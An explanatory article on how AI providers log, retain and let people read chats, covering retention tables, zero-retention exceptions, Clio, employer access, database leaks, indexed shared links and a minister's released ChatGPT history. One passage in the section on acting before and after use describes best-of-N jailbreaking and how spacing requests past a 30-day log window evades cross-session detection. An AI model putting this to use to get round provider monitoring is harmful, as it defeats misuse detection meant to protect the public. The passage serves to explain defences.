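# Monitored access to AI systems: what is logged, how long it is kept and who can read it later

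## What AI providers record, and how recording use differs from restricting it

Monitored access means that a company opens an AI model to a broad public on condition that it records their use and can examine the records later. Most commercial AI services work this way to some degree. The provider is the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A customer is an organisation that buys access for its staff or its own products, and a user is the person who types the prompts. A log is a stored record of use. It may hold content (the user's prompts and the model's answers) or metadata (facts about the session, such as the account, the time and the network address), and it often holds both.

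Providers have ordinary reasons to keep logs. A chat service has to show users their past conversations, a provider that wants to find misuse needs logs to search, and some laws require records. But a record made for one purpose can later serve another, and people the user never had in mind may later read it. For a model that could do serious harm, the main alternative to monitored access is restricted access, in which the provider approves people or organisations in advance and refuses everyone else.

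### The life of one request

Suppose an accounting firm builds an assistant for its staff on OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise a client's tax file, the firm's own software may save the text before sending it to OpenAI. OpenAI's deletion rules don't apply to that copy.

OpenAI can store data from a request in two ways, which its developer documentation, as of late November 2026, calls abuse-monitoring logs and application state. The company uses abuse-monitoring logs to enforce its usage rules. They may contain the prompt, the answer and the output of classifiers, which are programs that score a text for signs of a given kind of harm. A worrying score can lead to a flag, which marks the session or account for further review. The default retention period, the time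 before a record is deleted, is up to 30 days. OpenAI reserves the right to keep logs longer where the law requires it or where it considers longer storage reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

Application state is the data a feature must store to work. How long it is kept depends on which endpoint (an address within the API that handles one kind of task) the firm's programmers chose.

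| OpenAI endpoint | Abuse-monitoring log | Application state |
|---|---|---|
| Chat completions (one question, one answer) | 30 days | None, apart from short-lived technical data |
| Responses (the newer general endpoint) | 30 days | At least 30 days by default |
| Conversations | Until deleted | Until deleted |
| Files, batches, fine-tuning | 30 days | Until deleted |
| Audio transcription | None | None |

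The 30-day figure covers only part of the data the accounting firm leaves behind. If the firm's assistant uploads the tax file through the files endpoint, the file stays until someone deletes it or it reaches a preset expiry date. If the assistant passes text to an outside tool, the tool's operator applies its own retention rules. Some data lasts only minutes or hours. OpenAI holds a response for roughly ten minutes when a program runs it in the background and collects it later, and it stores audio output for an hour so that a spoken exchange can continue. It may also cache the intermediate numbers the model computed from a prompt, encrypted and for at most 24 hours, to avoid recomputing them when the same text comes in again.

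Providers also record metadata. For people who use ChatGPT directly, OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated on 10 September 2026, lists the network address, browser, date and time of each request, device identifiers, the features a person uses and the general area from which the device connects. Although this metadata doesn't include the content of a conversation, it can link the conversation to a person.

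ChatGPT keeps a saved chat until the user deletes it. A deleted chat disappears from view immediately, and according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already removed identifying details from it and unlinked it from the account. Files saved to the user's library can remain after the chat is deleted, because the user has to delete them separately. OpenAI may also retain content after it bans an account, and it keeps an audit record of each erasure request to prove that it complied.

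A provider can keep some parts of a record much longer than others. For Anthropic's commercial products, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the standard retention period for text sent through the API. If a classifier flags a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Someone reviewing the record in the sixth year could therefore find a bad score but no text to check it against.

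### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Some customers negotiate zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement that the provider will not store their prompts and responses after processing a request, subject to stated exceptions. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *API and data retention* defined the company's original ZDR arrangement as one in which no prompt or response is stored after the API returns the response.

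ZDR agreements have exceptions. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep its text for up to two years. It may also keep data when the law requires it, and it retains the results of its safety classifiers. The agreements do not cover features that require storage. For example, if a ZDR customer submits a large batch of requests for later processing, Anthropic stores them for 29 days. In most such cases, the API does not warn the customer that the request is not covered. Anthropic's most capable models require 30 days of retention and are not available under the original ZDR arrangement unless the company expressly authorises it.

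OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) option has similar gaps. Its endpoints for files and conversations may still store a ZDR customer's data, and if a scan of an uploaded image suggests child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for human review, regardless of the contract. Customers of either company have to request ZDR, and OpenAI requires approval.

### Four separate questions

Much confusion about AI and privacy comes from treating four questions as one, even though knowing the answer to one is very little help in answering the others. The questions are whether a record exists, whether the provider trains models on it, who holds it, and who may read it.

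A provider can store data without training on it, and data can still influence a model after the provider deletes it. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless a customer opts in, but by default it keeps most of that data in logs for 30 days. Temporary chats in ChatGPT do not appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. When a Claude user deletes a chat, Anthropic excludes it from future training, but the chat's influence remains in any model already trained on it and in training runs under way.

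*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 policy documents from six large American developers and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumer chats by default but typically excluded business customers' data. The study relied on what companies disclose and did not inspect their systems, so it is good evidence about their defaults but weaker evidence about what they do in practice. The finding for Amazon rests on a notice in the chatbot itself, because the written policies did not address the matter.

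The company that holds a record is not always the one that built the model. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon handles the data and sets the rules. Google stores abuse-monitoring logs for its own frontier models inside the customer's cloud environment for up to 30 days, but it keeps prompts, context and answers from developers who use its Gemini API for 55 days. Customers can also keep copies. OpenAI's compliance platform, which lets large customers audit their employees' use, retains its logs for 30 days, and OpenAI advises customers who want them for longer to download them continuously and apply their own policies.

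Whoever holds an encrypted record cannot read it without the key. A customer-managed key is an encryption key that the customer controls and can withdraw. OpenAI lets customers use such keys for application state. Google does not apply them to the abuse-monitoring logs just described, even though those logs are stored in the customer's environment.

### Who can read a record

| Reader | What gives them access |
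|---|---|
| Software | Automatic scanning of requests and logs |
| Provider's staff and contractors | A flag, a technical fault or a legal task |
| Customer's administrators | Control of the organisation's accounts |
| Courts and parties to a lawsuit | An order to preserve or produce records |
| Police and other authorities | A legal demand, or the provider's own decision to report |
| Outsiders | A breach, a link that the user shared, or the sale of the company |

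Software reads nearly everything, but companies often leave this out of their assurances. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that a promise that employees cannot see data does not rule out access by the company's systems. A program needs a text in readable form to scan it, wherever the text is stored.

Staff or contractors read a much smaller share of stored conversations, a practice providers call human review. According to OpenAI's enterprise privacy page, as captured by the policy archive ConductAtlas in July 2026, the company limited access to stored API data to specialised contractors and to employees who needed it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance. Microsoft lets authorised employees read flagged prompts only from secured workstations, and a team manager has to approve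 each request for access. Such controls limit who can read the data and leave a record if someone breaks the rules, but they don't prevent access under a court order.

An employee is often more exposed to the employer than to the provider. In the accounting firm, the person most likely to read the question about the tax file is someone else at the firm. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns users of work accounts that an administrator may be able to export, audit, retain or delete their prompts, files and conversation history.

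The remaining readers are neither the provider nor its customers. OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to disclose user data to authorities to comply with a legal obligation, to protect public safety, or when it determines in its "sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. Under the policy, user data may also pass to a successor along with other assets in a merger or bankruptcy.

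### Acting after use and acting before it

Monitored access mostly takes effect after the user has submitted a request, when the provider finds misuse in the logs, closes the account and perhaps alerts someone. It also deters misuse, but only by people who know about the record and believe it can be traced to them. Using a stolen account or a false name weakens deterrence but has little effect on detection.

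Real-time classifiers let a provider block a request on the spot, but a classifier that checks one request at a time misses misuse spread thinly across many. The DeepLearning.AI article gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. The series is unmistakable, even though a single attempt may look like an awkward question. Cross-session detection looks for misuse by analysing many requests together, across time or accounts, so its reach depends on how long the provider keeps them. If an attacker spaces related requests six weeks apart, a 30-day log will never contain two of them at once.

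Under restricted access, the provider decides who may use the model before any use takes place, so the people it turns away have no conversations to record. This excludes legitimate users who fail to qualify, whereas monitoring affects legitimate users by storing what they write. Restriction alone also doesn't reveal how approved people or organisations later use the model, because the provider judges them only at the time of approval.

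A service can vet its users and also record them, or it can vet them instead of recording them. Zero data retention (ZDR) is an example of the second approach. OpenAI approves a customer in advance, excludes the customer's content from its abuse logs and makes the customer responsible for ensuring that its own users follow the rules.

### How much a later reader finds

The retention period determines how much a later reader can find. If a service receives *r* requests a day and deletes each record after *T* days, then after its first *T* days it always holds records of *r* × *T* requests, because each day's new records replace the oldest day's.

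King and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps consumer chats for 30 days if the user has opted out of training and for five years otherwise. A person who sends ten prompts a day has 300 of them in storage under the shorter period and about 18,260 under the longer. Anyone who gains access on a given day, whether a hacker or a litigant, therefore finds about 61 times as much under the longer period.

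That figure assumes steady traffic. A growing service had less traffic in the past, so if traffic doubled every year, the ratio would fall to about 17.5. Exceptions to deletion make the store larger. If a provider deletes ordinary text after 30 days but flags one request in a hundred and keeps those for two years, the flagged text adds another seven days' worth of traffic to the store, nearly a quarter more. All of this added text comes from conversations that a classifier found suspicious, rightly or wrongly.

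A legal hold is a duty, often set by a court, to keep records that the provider would otherwise delete. Old records stay while new traffic arrives, so a service that normally keeps records for 30 days holds 395 days of traffic one year into the hold, about thirteen times its usual amount, and the total keeps rising until the hold ends. In 2025 a court imposed such a duty on OpenAI in a copyright suit brought by The New York Times, and the order covered even chats that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero data retention (ZDR) customers, because the company had never kept their data.

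## Consumer chatbots: how long chats are kept and who at the company can read them

Unless a court intervenes, how long a personal chat is kept depends on the provider's published rules and a few settings that the user can change. The table compares ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. It is based on OpenAI's help pages from October and December 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* as of July 2026, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) from October, and Microsoft's pages for the Copilot app it updated on 18 August 2026. Employer and school accounts are subject to different rules.

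| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them; copies for training, up to 5 years | 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | User can return to them at any time (older app: 18 months) |
| Deleted chats | Off OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with exceptions | Off Anthropic's systems within 30 days, with exceptions | Copies that reviewers have seen remain | User can delete one chat or the whole history |
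| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | "Incognito" chats, never used for training | 72 hours | None among the listed privacy controls |
| Flagged or reviewed chats | No fixed limit after a ban | Text 2 years, safety scores 7 years | Up to 3 years | No stated period |
| Training by default | Yes | Yes, unless the user declines | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | No (older app: yes) |
| Human readers | Authorised staff and outside contractors | Designated safety staff; a few training staff | Google's reviewers and outside contractors | Older app: trained reviewers and outside researchers |

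### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a chat may not remove copies that the company has already unlinked from the user's account. Google disconnects some Gemini chats from users' accounts before passing them to contractors for review. It keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original, because the copies are no longer tied to the account. OpenAI's exception for unlinked chats has the same effect. Unlinking hides the user's account from reviewers, but it doesn't remove a name or address that the user typed into the chat.

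Suppose a woman describes a rash to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 1 June 2026 and deletes all three chats the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic normally erase their copies by early July. If a reviewer has already seen the Gemini chat, Google may keep that copy until mid-2029. If Anthropic's software wrongly flagged her questions as a breach of the rules, the company may keep the text until June 2028 and the chat's safety score until June 2033.

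Anthropic and Google also keep data longer when users send feedback. When a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under one of Claude's answers, Anthropic keeps the related data for five years. Google normally keeps a Gemini chat for 72 hours if the user has turned off Keep activity, the setting that saves chats and lets Google train on them. But if that user sends feedback, it includes up to 24 hours of earlier conversation, along with any uploaded files, and Google may keep all of that for three years.

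Temporary chats differ in how private they are. A temporary ChatGPT conversation creates no new memories, but it can draw on existing ones if the user leaves personalisation on. If the user later saves the chat, the ordinary rules apply to it. In all these services, the provider can still read a temporary chat for as long as it stores it. Meta offers a stricter version called Incognito Chat. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, it runs in a secure environment that the company cannot see into, and conversations disappear by default. The drawback of this design is that the company cannot examine a conversation later if the user turns out to have been planning a crime.

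### Anthropic's 2025 change of terms

King and colleagues found that until September 2025, Anthropic trained on a consumer's chats only if the user had explicitly agreed. This made it the exception among the large American providers. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) replaced that rule for the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions run from those accounts. The change did not apply to business, government or school plans, or to the API.

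New users chose at sign-up whether to allow training on their chats. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October 2025 to answer it, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The deadline was originally 28 September; Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records the later date. Users who allowed training also accepted storage for five years. The new terms covered only new chats and old ones that the user resumed, so adding a question to a conversation from 2024 brought that conversation under the new terms.

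Anthropic described this as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out consent, and *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (Field) also said that training would happen unless users declined. Both descriptions, as a choice and as an opt-out, are fair. Everybody had to answer, but the training switch in the pop-up was already on, so a user who pressed "Accept" without changing it agreed to training.

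The company gave two reasons: the chats would help future models get better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. The second reason is plausible, since a classifier needs examples of harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones. But in the announcement, the company didn't estimate the gain or explain why it chose five years rather than two.

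According to Anthropic's help page of July 2026, the company removes a chat from its back-end systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. The page lists no automatic expiry for chats that the user leaves in place. The announcement had promised users who declined training that they would stay on the "existing 30-day data retention period", so King and colleagues compared 30 days with five years. But a user who declined and never deletes anything may have years of conversations in storage, and for that user the gap between the two groups is smaller than in this comparison.

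In July 2026, Anthropic still used all of its retention periods in the table and still kept feedback for five years. The help page is more specific than the announcement about the training data, saying that it is in the company's training pipelines "in a de-identified format". Anthropic revised its privacy policy in January and July 2026, and its summaries of those revisions list no change to any retention period. The July revision added new kinds of data to the policy, including what users supply to confirm their age or identity and what passes between Claude and the apps they connect to it.

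### Defaults across six developers

King and colleagues examined what consumers could learn about such practices from the companies' own documents. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates account for nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. All six belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. For each company, the researchers started from the main privacy policy and followed its links. They also opened a new account with each chatbot to find documents that appear only at sign-up or in the settings. They needed six documents to cover OpenAI alone.

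The team then coded the texts by hand, sorting passages into categories and comparing the companies on each one. Most categories came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state law that gives residents rights to see, correct and delete data about them. Others came from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the team added new ones for practices specific to chatbots, such as training on conversations. A second member checked each coder's work. The team didn't use language models for the coding because it didn't trust them to be accurate.

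The policies described here are as of May 2025, apart from Anthropic's later change. The finding that all six companies train on consumer chats by default needs updating, because Microsoft now tells users of the updated Copilot app that it does not train foundation models on their prompts, answers or files. Microsoft may still use Copilot conversations to personalise Bing, Edge and MSN, and in some cases to choose advertisements, unless the user turns the settings off.

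The study is less clear about storage than its abstract is. Its summary table lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but the text says every developer appears to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. "Indefinitely" also covers different situations. OpenAI keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, whereas Meta reserves the right to keep information as long as it needs it to provide its products, meet legal duties or protect its interests. If keeping chats without an expiry date counts as indefinite, Claude would seem to belong on the list too.

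The study raises a concern about long storage because people explain themselves to a chatbot, so a chat history reveals more than a list of searches. It gives the example of a user who reveals that they have HIV and how they caught it.

The finding on children rests on weaker evidence. King and colleagues concluded that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. Google stated that it trains on the chats of teenagers who opt in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI train on teenagers' chats because these companies accepted users from the age of 13 and described no separate treatment for them. However, it is uncertain whether Amazon accepted teenagers, because it did according to the study's text but not according to its table. Microsoft accepted minors but excluded signed-in users under 18 from training. Anthropic barred minors, though at the time it did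 not check ages when someone opened an account.

The study ends with five recommendations:

- Congress should pass a comprehensive federal privacy law.
- Lawmakers should require companies to obtain consent before they train on chats, and should never let them enrol children by default.
- Developers should explain their AI practices in the main privacy policy and in standard, readable documents.
- They should filter personal information out of chats by default.
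- They should invest in designs that need less personal data, such as models that run on the user's own machine.

Of these, the consent rule would change the most, because few people alter a default they never see. Business customers already have that protection, so it is workable. Its drawbacks are harder to judge. If Anthropic is right that ordinary chats improve its misuse detectors, having fewer chats to train on would make the detectors somewhat worse, but neither side has published a measurement. Filtering is easier but does less, because it removes names, phone numbers and similar details while leaving the story around them. Among the policies the team read, only Microsoft's described filtering chats this way before training.

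### When staff read a chat

OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read consumer chats to provide support, handle abuse and legal matters, and improve its models. They may also open API data for all of these purposes except improving models. A consumer who opts out of training rules out only that last purpose, so people may still read their chats for the others. OpenAI logs every access, which should discourage staff from reading chats out of curiosity and would help the company investigate a leak.

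Similarly, Google's reviewers do not read conversations to improve Gemini if the user has turned Keep activity off or is using a temporary chat. They may still read them to protect Google, its users or the public. Microsoft offered no way to opt out of human review in the older Copilot app, saying it needed people to investigate suspected violations. It also let outside research organisations review conversation logs, for example to learn what people ask when they look for extremist material.

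By default, Anthropic employees cannot open a consumer's conversations. The exceptions are when the user agrees to share a chat as part of feedback and when designated members of the Trust & Safety team need one to enforce the usage rules. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, a few people involved in model training can also read chats that users release for training, but only after the company separates the data from the user's email address and other identifiers.

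It is unclear how many chats reviewers read. Google says "a subset" and Microsoft says "some", which could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. King and colleagues cite a 2025 *Business Insider* investigation in which contractors who reviewed Meta's chatbot said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the material. OpenAI and Google both warn users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see, which is sensible advice given what the contractors described. A reviewer who sees a threat also has to decide whether to tell the police, a question that became urgent after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

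### Clio: studying chats in bulk

A provider can learn much of what it wants to know without anyone reading a particular conversation. For example, it may want to know how many people use a model for legal advice or whether a new kind of fraud is spreading. In December 2024, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic published *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use*, which describes a four-step system for answering such questions in which only software reads the conversations.

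1. **Summarise.** A language model reads each conversation and writes a short account of what the user wanted, under instructions to leave out names and other private details. Clio also notes simple facts such as the language and the number of turns.
2. **Group.** Software converts each summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then gathers neighbouring summaries into groups.
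3. **Describe.** A model reads a sample of summaries from one group, along with some from just outside it for contrast, and writes a title and a description. It then arranges the groups under broader headings.
4. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group that comes from too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model checks the remaining descriptions for private information before analysts see them.

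The woman with the rash might have told Claude her name, her employer and the medicine she had started that week. The summary of her chat would read something like "user asks whether a new medicine can cause a skin reaction" and would be grouped with thousands of others under a heading about side effects. An analyst would see the heading and how common such chats were.

The researchers ran Clio on a million Claude conversations and found that coding was the most common use. They also found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Someone reading the chats one by one would probably have missed it, because none of the requests looked alarming alone. Such cross-session detection makes aggregate analysis useful for enforcement as well as market research. For safety work, Anthropic allowed a small number of authorised staff to trace Clio's results back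 to individual accounts, so the method's privacy depends partly on what the company uses it for.

Clio dates from 2024, and Anthropic used it in 2025 for its Economic Index, a series of reports that match conversations to the tasks of different occupations. Chatterji and colleagues took the idea further in *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025), which used automated classifiers to sort messages into topics so that the researchers never had to read them. Anthropic now also uses tools developed from its work on this kind of analysis to filter or obscure sensitive details in its training chats.

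Liu and colleagues at Google responded most directly to Clio's weak point in *Urania: Differentially Private Insights into AI Use* (2025). They built a similar pipeline with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. Clio has no such limit. Its protection depends on models following an instruction to omit private details, on other models detecting when they fail, and on the minimum group size.

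Each of these steps can let private information through. If Clio required 50 accounts before showing a group, and 60 employees of one firm asked Claude about the same secret merger, the group would pass the test and an accurate description of it would reveal the merger. One person with enough accounts could also pass the test alone. The last step can also hide a dangerous user, because it removes very small groups, and a single person planning something terrible would belong to one. Clio also leaves the original conversations in place, so a court or a hacker can get them during the ordinary retention period, even if the company's analysts avoid reading them.

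### What an employer can see

Administrators of a work account can read its chats. Under its US privacy policy of May 2026, OpenAI may also tell an employer that someone has opened a personal account with a work email address.

Administrators at large customers can use software to collect chats in bulk through OpenAI's Compliance API and feed them into the systems the customer uses for audits and lawsuits. Microsoft's Purview and Google's Vault do similar work for organisations whose staff use Copilot and Gemini.

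The employer can also decide how long records are kept. In a managed workspace, OpenAI applies the organisation's retention policy to chats, so a conversation may be deleted sooner than the employee expects. The same policy covers saved files in Enterprise, education and healthcare workspaces. The limits on what an organisation can choose vary by product. OpenAI's listing in Slack's app directory gives a minimum retention period of 90 days for a workspace.

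An administrator can use the Compliance API to fetch a file from an employee's library only while the file is active. Once the employee deletes it, a request returns an error, although OpenAI's backups may hold the file for another 30 days, or longer if security or the law requires. Some files that never reach the library expire after 48 hours. A compliance program that collects files every night will catch most of them, and the employer keeps its copies even if the employee later deletes the originals, but a program that runs only when a dispute begins may find very little.

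Some employees keep their chats out of the administrator's tools by using a personal account for work. The consumer rules then apply to whatever they paste in, and ChatGPT uses it for training by default. Monitoring software on an office computer may still record the text.

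## Chats read by outsiders: exposed databases, public links and information requests

Providers tell users in their privacy policies that the provider's staff, its contractors, an employer or the authorities may read their chats. In 2025 and 2026, chats also reached security researchers, strangers using search engines and a magazine journalist. Some companies left stored chats unsecured, some users pressed a share button without knowing how widely the chat could be seen, and one British minister's chats were released under freedom of information law.

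### Open databases

In January 2025 the cloud-security firm Wiz examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose R1 model had just become famous. Within minutes its researchers found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log lines in plain text, including chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. An intruder could have altered the data as well as read it. Wiz told the company, which "promptly secured" the database, though Wiz did not say how long that took.

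Many log lines record only technical events, so a million lines represent fewer than a million conversations. Wiz also limited its queries for ethical reasons, so its report does not establish how many people's chats were readable.

A shorter retention period would have done little for DeepSeek's users. The oldest entries dated from 6 January, and Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz announced its discovery on a Wednesday, which was 29 January. The data was therefore at most about three weeks old, and the 30-day limit that OpenAI and Anthropic normally apply to API text would have deleted none of it. A seven-day limit would have removed about two-thirds of the lines if traffic had been steady, but probably less, since DeepSeek was gaining users quickly that month. A password would have prevented the exposure, and leaving the chat text out of the logs would have helped more than a shorter retention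 period. Engineers use such logs to find out which part of a service failed and when, and metadata is often enough for that.

The largest known exposure of 2026, by number of messages, came from Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that claims more than 50 million users. The app, made by Codeway, is a "wrapper": it sends what people type to a model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and displays the answer. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, a security researcher who goes by Harry gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users because Codeway had set up its storage wrongly. The database held each user's complete history, with the times of the chats and the name the user had given the chatbot. Some users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly. Harry analysed a sample of a million messages from 60,000 people.

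Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that Harry alerted Codeway on 20 January 2026 and that the company fixed the mistake within hours. The database may have been open for a long time before that.

The totals are uncertain. An OECD incident monitor entry, *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), credits researchers at CovertLabs and gives 406 million records from more than 18 million users. A record need not be a message, which could explain why the first number is higher but not why the second is lower. Estimates of how many other apps leak data differ even more. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) says Harry found the same flaw in 103 of 200 iPhone apps, or about half, while the OECD entry says that 196 of 198 apps, most of them AI-powered, had leaked user data.

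Deleting chats after 30 days would have protected anyone who stopped using Codeway's app before late December. The 25 million people whose complete histories it kept presumably included many who had tried the app once and forgotten about it. Deletion would also prevent people from reopening old conversations, which they like to do. Storing the history on each user's phone would keep that feature without putting everyone's chats in one place.

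The model providers' retention rules did not cover Codeway's own copy, and people may not have heard of the company that holds such a copy. 302.ai sells access to models from several developers, and other businesses build products on its service. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files in a publicly accessible 302.ai storage area. Images, video and audio took up about 98% of the space, but the files also included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth. Several logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer, whose shoppers had probably never heard of 302.ai. The data went offline after Cybernews contacted the company, and the researchers found no evidence that criminals had copied it.

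Users had probably typed the addresses and birth dates themselves. Software could have removed those details before saving each chat, which would have made many of the logs harder to trace to a person.

Vyro AI, which makes the image generator ImagineArt and several chatbots, left a server exposed that held only a few days of logs at a time, according to Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server*. Privacy advocates ask for retention periods this short. But search engines had indexed the database as early as February, so it may have been open for months, according to Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*. Short retention limits what a visitor can find on a single day, which is the amount the earlier calculation of stored traffic measures, but someone who came back every few days could have collected months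 of prompts.

The Vyro logs also contained access tokens, which keep a person signed in. An attacker with a working token could have opened the account and read chats much older than the logs, so what the logs contained mattered more than how long Vyro kept them.

These leaks became public because a researcher happened to look. HD Moore, a security researcher, tried to find leaks that nobody notices. From July to November 2026, his team submitted about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a different fake secret, such as a password. The team used each secret only once, with a single provider, so if anyone later tried it, they knew where the leak had started. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, reports that three providers had suffered breaches without knowing it and that some resellers logged the prompts they passed along. The security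 firm Dragos published the results in November. The test can't detect a thief who copies a password but never tries it, so the true number of breaches could be higher.

### Shared links in search results

ChatGPT, Grok and Claude all let a user share a conversation by placing a copy at its own web address. Anyone with the address can open the page, and a search engine that finds it can list it in search results, though many people treat the link like a private message to a friend or colleague. Site owners can tell search engines not to list these pages.

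In mid-2025, a ChatGPT chat could appear in Google only if the user chose to share it and then ticked a box allowing search engines to show it, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*. A notice warned that the chat could appear in search results. According to Search Engine Land, OpenAI wanted useful conversations to reach more people.

Google indexed chats that their owners seem to have thought were private, some of them highly personal. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) put the number of indexed ChatGPT conversations at over 4,500. A year later, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) put it at almost 100,000. The larger number is probably closer to the full extent, though neither article separates chats made public by mistake from those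 people meant to publish.

*OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 5 August 2025) reported that OpenAI removed the option soon after the press coverage began. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the feature "introduced too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things". The company also began working to remove the indexed pages from search results.

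Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, used the episode to promote Grok as an alternative. Less than three weeks later, Martin (2025) reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, by Google's estimate. Grok's share button made each shared chat available to search engines without warning users. Strangers could read questions about medicine and psychology, at least one password, and uploaded spreadsheets and other files.

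Some of the people affected knew the technology well. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had used Grok to summarise some blog posts for colleagues and learned from the reporter that the page was on Google. X users had been warning about the problem since January. xAI did not answer Martin's questions and did not immediately respond to Nolan.

ChatGPT had far more users than Grok and far fewer indexed chats, which suggests that the tick box prevented a lot of accidental publication. The comparison is rough, because Grok's pages accumulated over months while OpenAI called its feature a "short-lived experiment". The box still failed for some people, who may have thought they had to tick it for a friend to open the link. OpenAI's help pages may have added to the confusion, since OpenAI apparently stated on one of them at some point that shared links "are not designed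 to show up in public search results".

A clearer warning would therefore have helped Grok's users most. ChatGPT already had a warning, so the safer design was to remove the option to make a chat searchable, as OpenAI later did. The problem dated back to at least 2023, when Google removed shared chats with its Bard chatbot from search results. In August 2025, Meta was still allowing search engines to index chats shared from its AI app.

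A similar exposure affected Claude in July 2026, when members of a Reddit forum found a long list of shared conversations on Google. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic told Nolan that it gives search engines no directory of shared chats and that nobody can guess the links. Even if both statements are true, a search engine may still find a link that someone has posted on a public site. The search described on Reddit soon stopped working, but many of the pages remained available to anyone who already had the address.

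Expiry dates would have reduced that remaining exposure. If shared links had stopped working after 30 days unless renewed, most old conversations would have been offline before the forum found them, except for any copies in web archives. Providers could also let people share a single answer instead of the whole conversation, which would have been enough for a colleague who only needed a summary.

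### Officials' chats under freedom-of-information law

Britain's Freedom of Information Act lets people request information held by a public authority without a lawsuit or court order. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said in an interview that he often had conversations with ChatGPT. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) records a request on 14 January for the complete history of his account. The requester argued that the history was government data because Kyle used ChatGPT in his job, even if he owned the account. The department refused the request on 11 February.

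It received a narrower request the same day, for prompts and answers from Kyle's use of ChatGPT as secretary of state. The department's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) shows that it released these on 11 March. New Scientist called the release a world first, though the magazine received only a handful of conversations because the department treated many of the others as private.

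According to The Independent, Kyle had asked why small businesses in the UK were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would give him a wide audience, and what "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. None of this was especially sensitive, but it let the public see that a minister was putting policy questions to a commercial chatbot, and what answers he got.

The release encouraged researchers in Canada and Australia to try similar requests, but New Scientist says many failed as governments relied more on legal exemptions. In Britain, the response to a request about Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, was that she had not used ChatGPT in her official role. The magazine's reporter also asked for internal messages about the Kyle story. The department's *Emails and messages relating to a media query* records that it refused, and the reporter says it called the request vexatious and said it would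 take too long to process.

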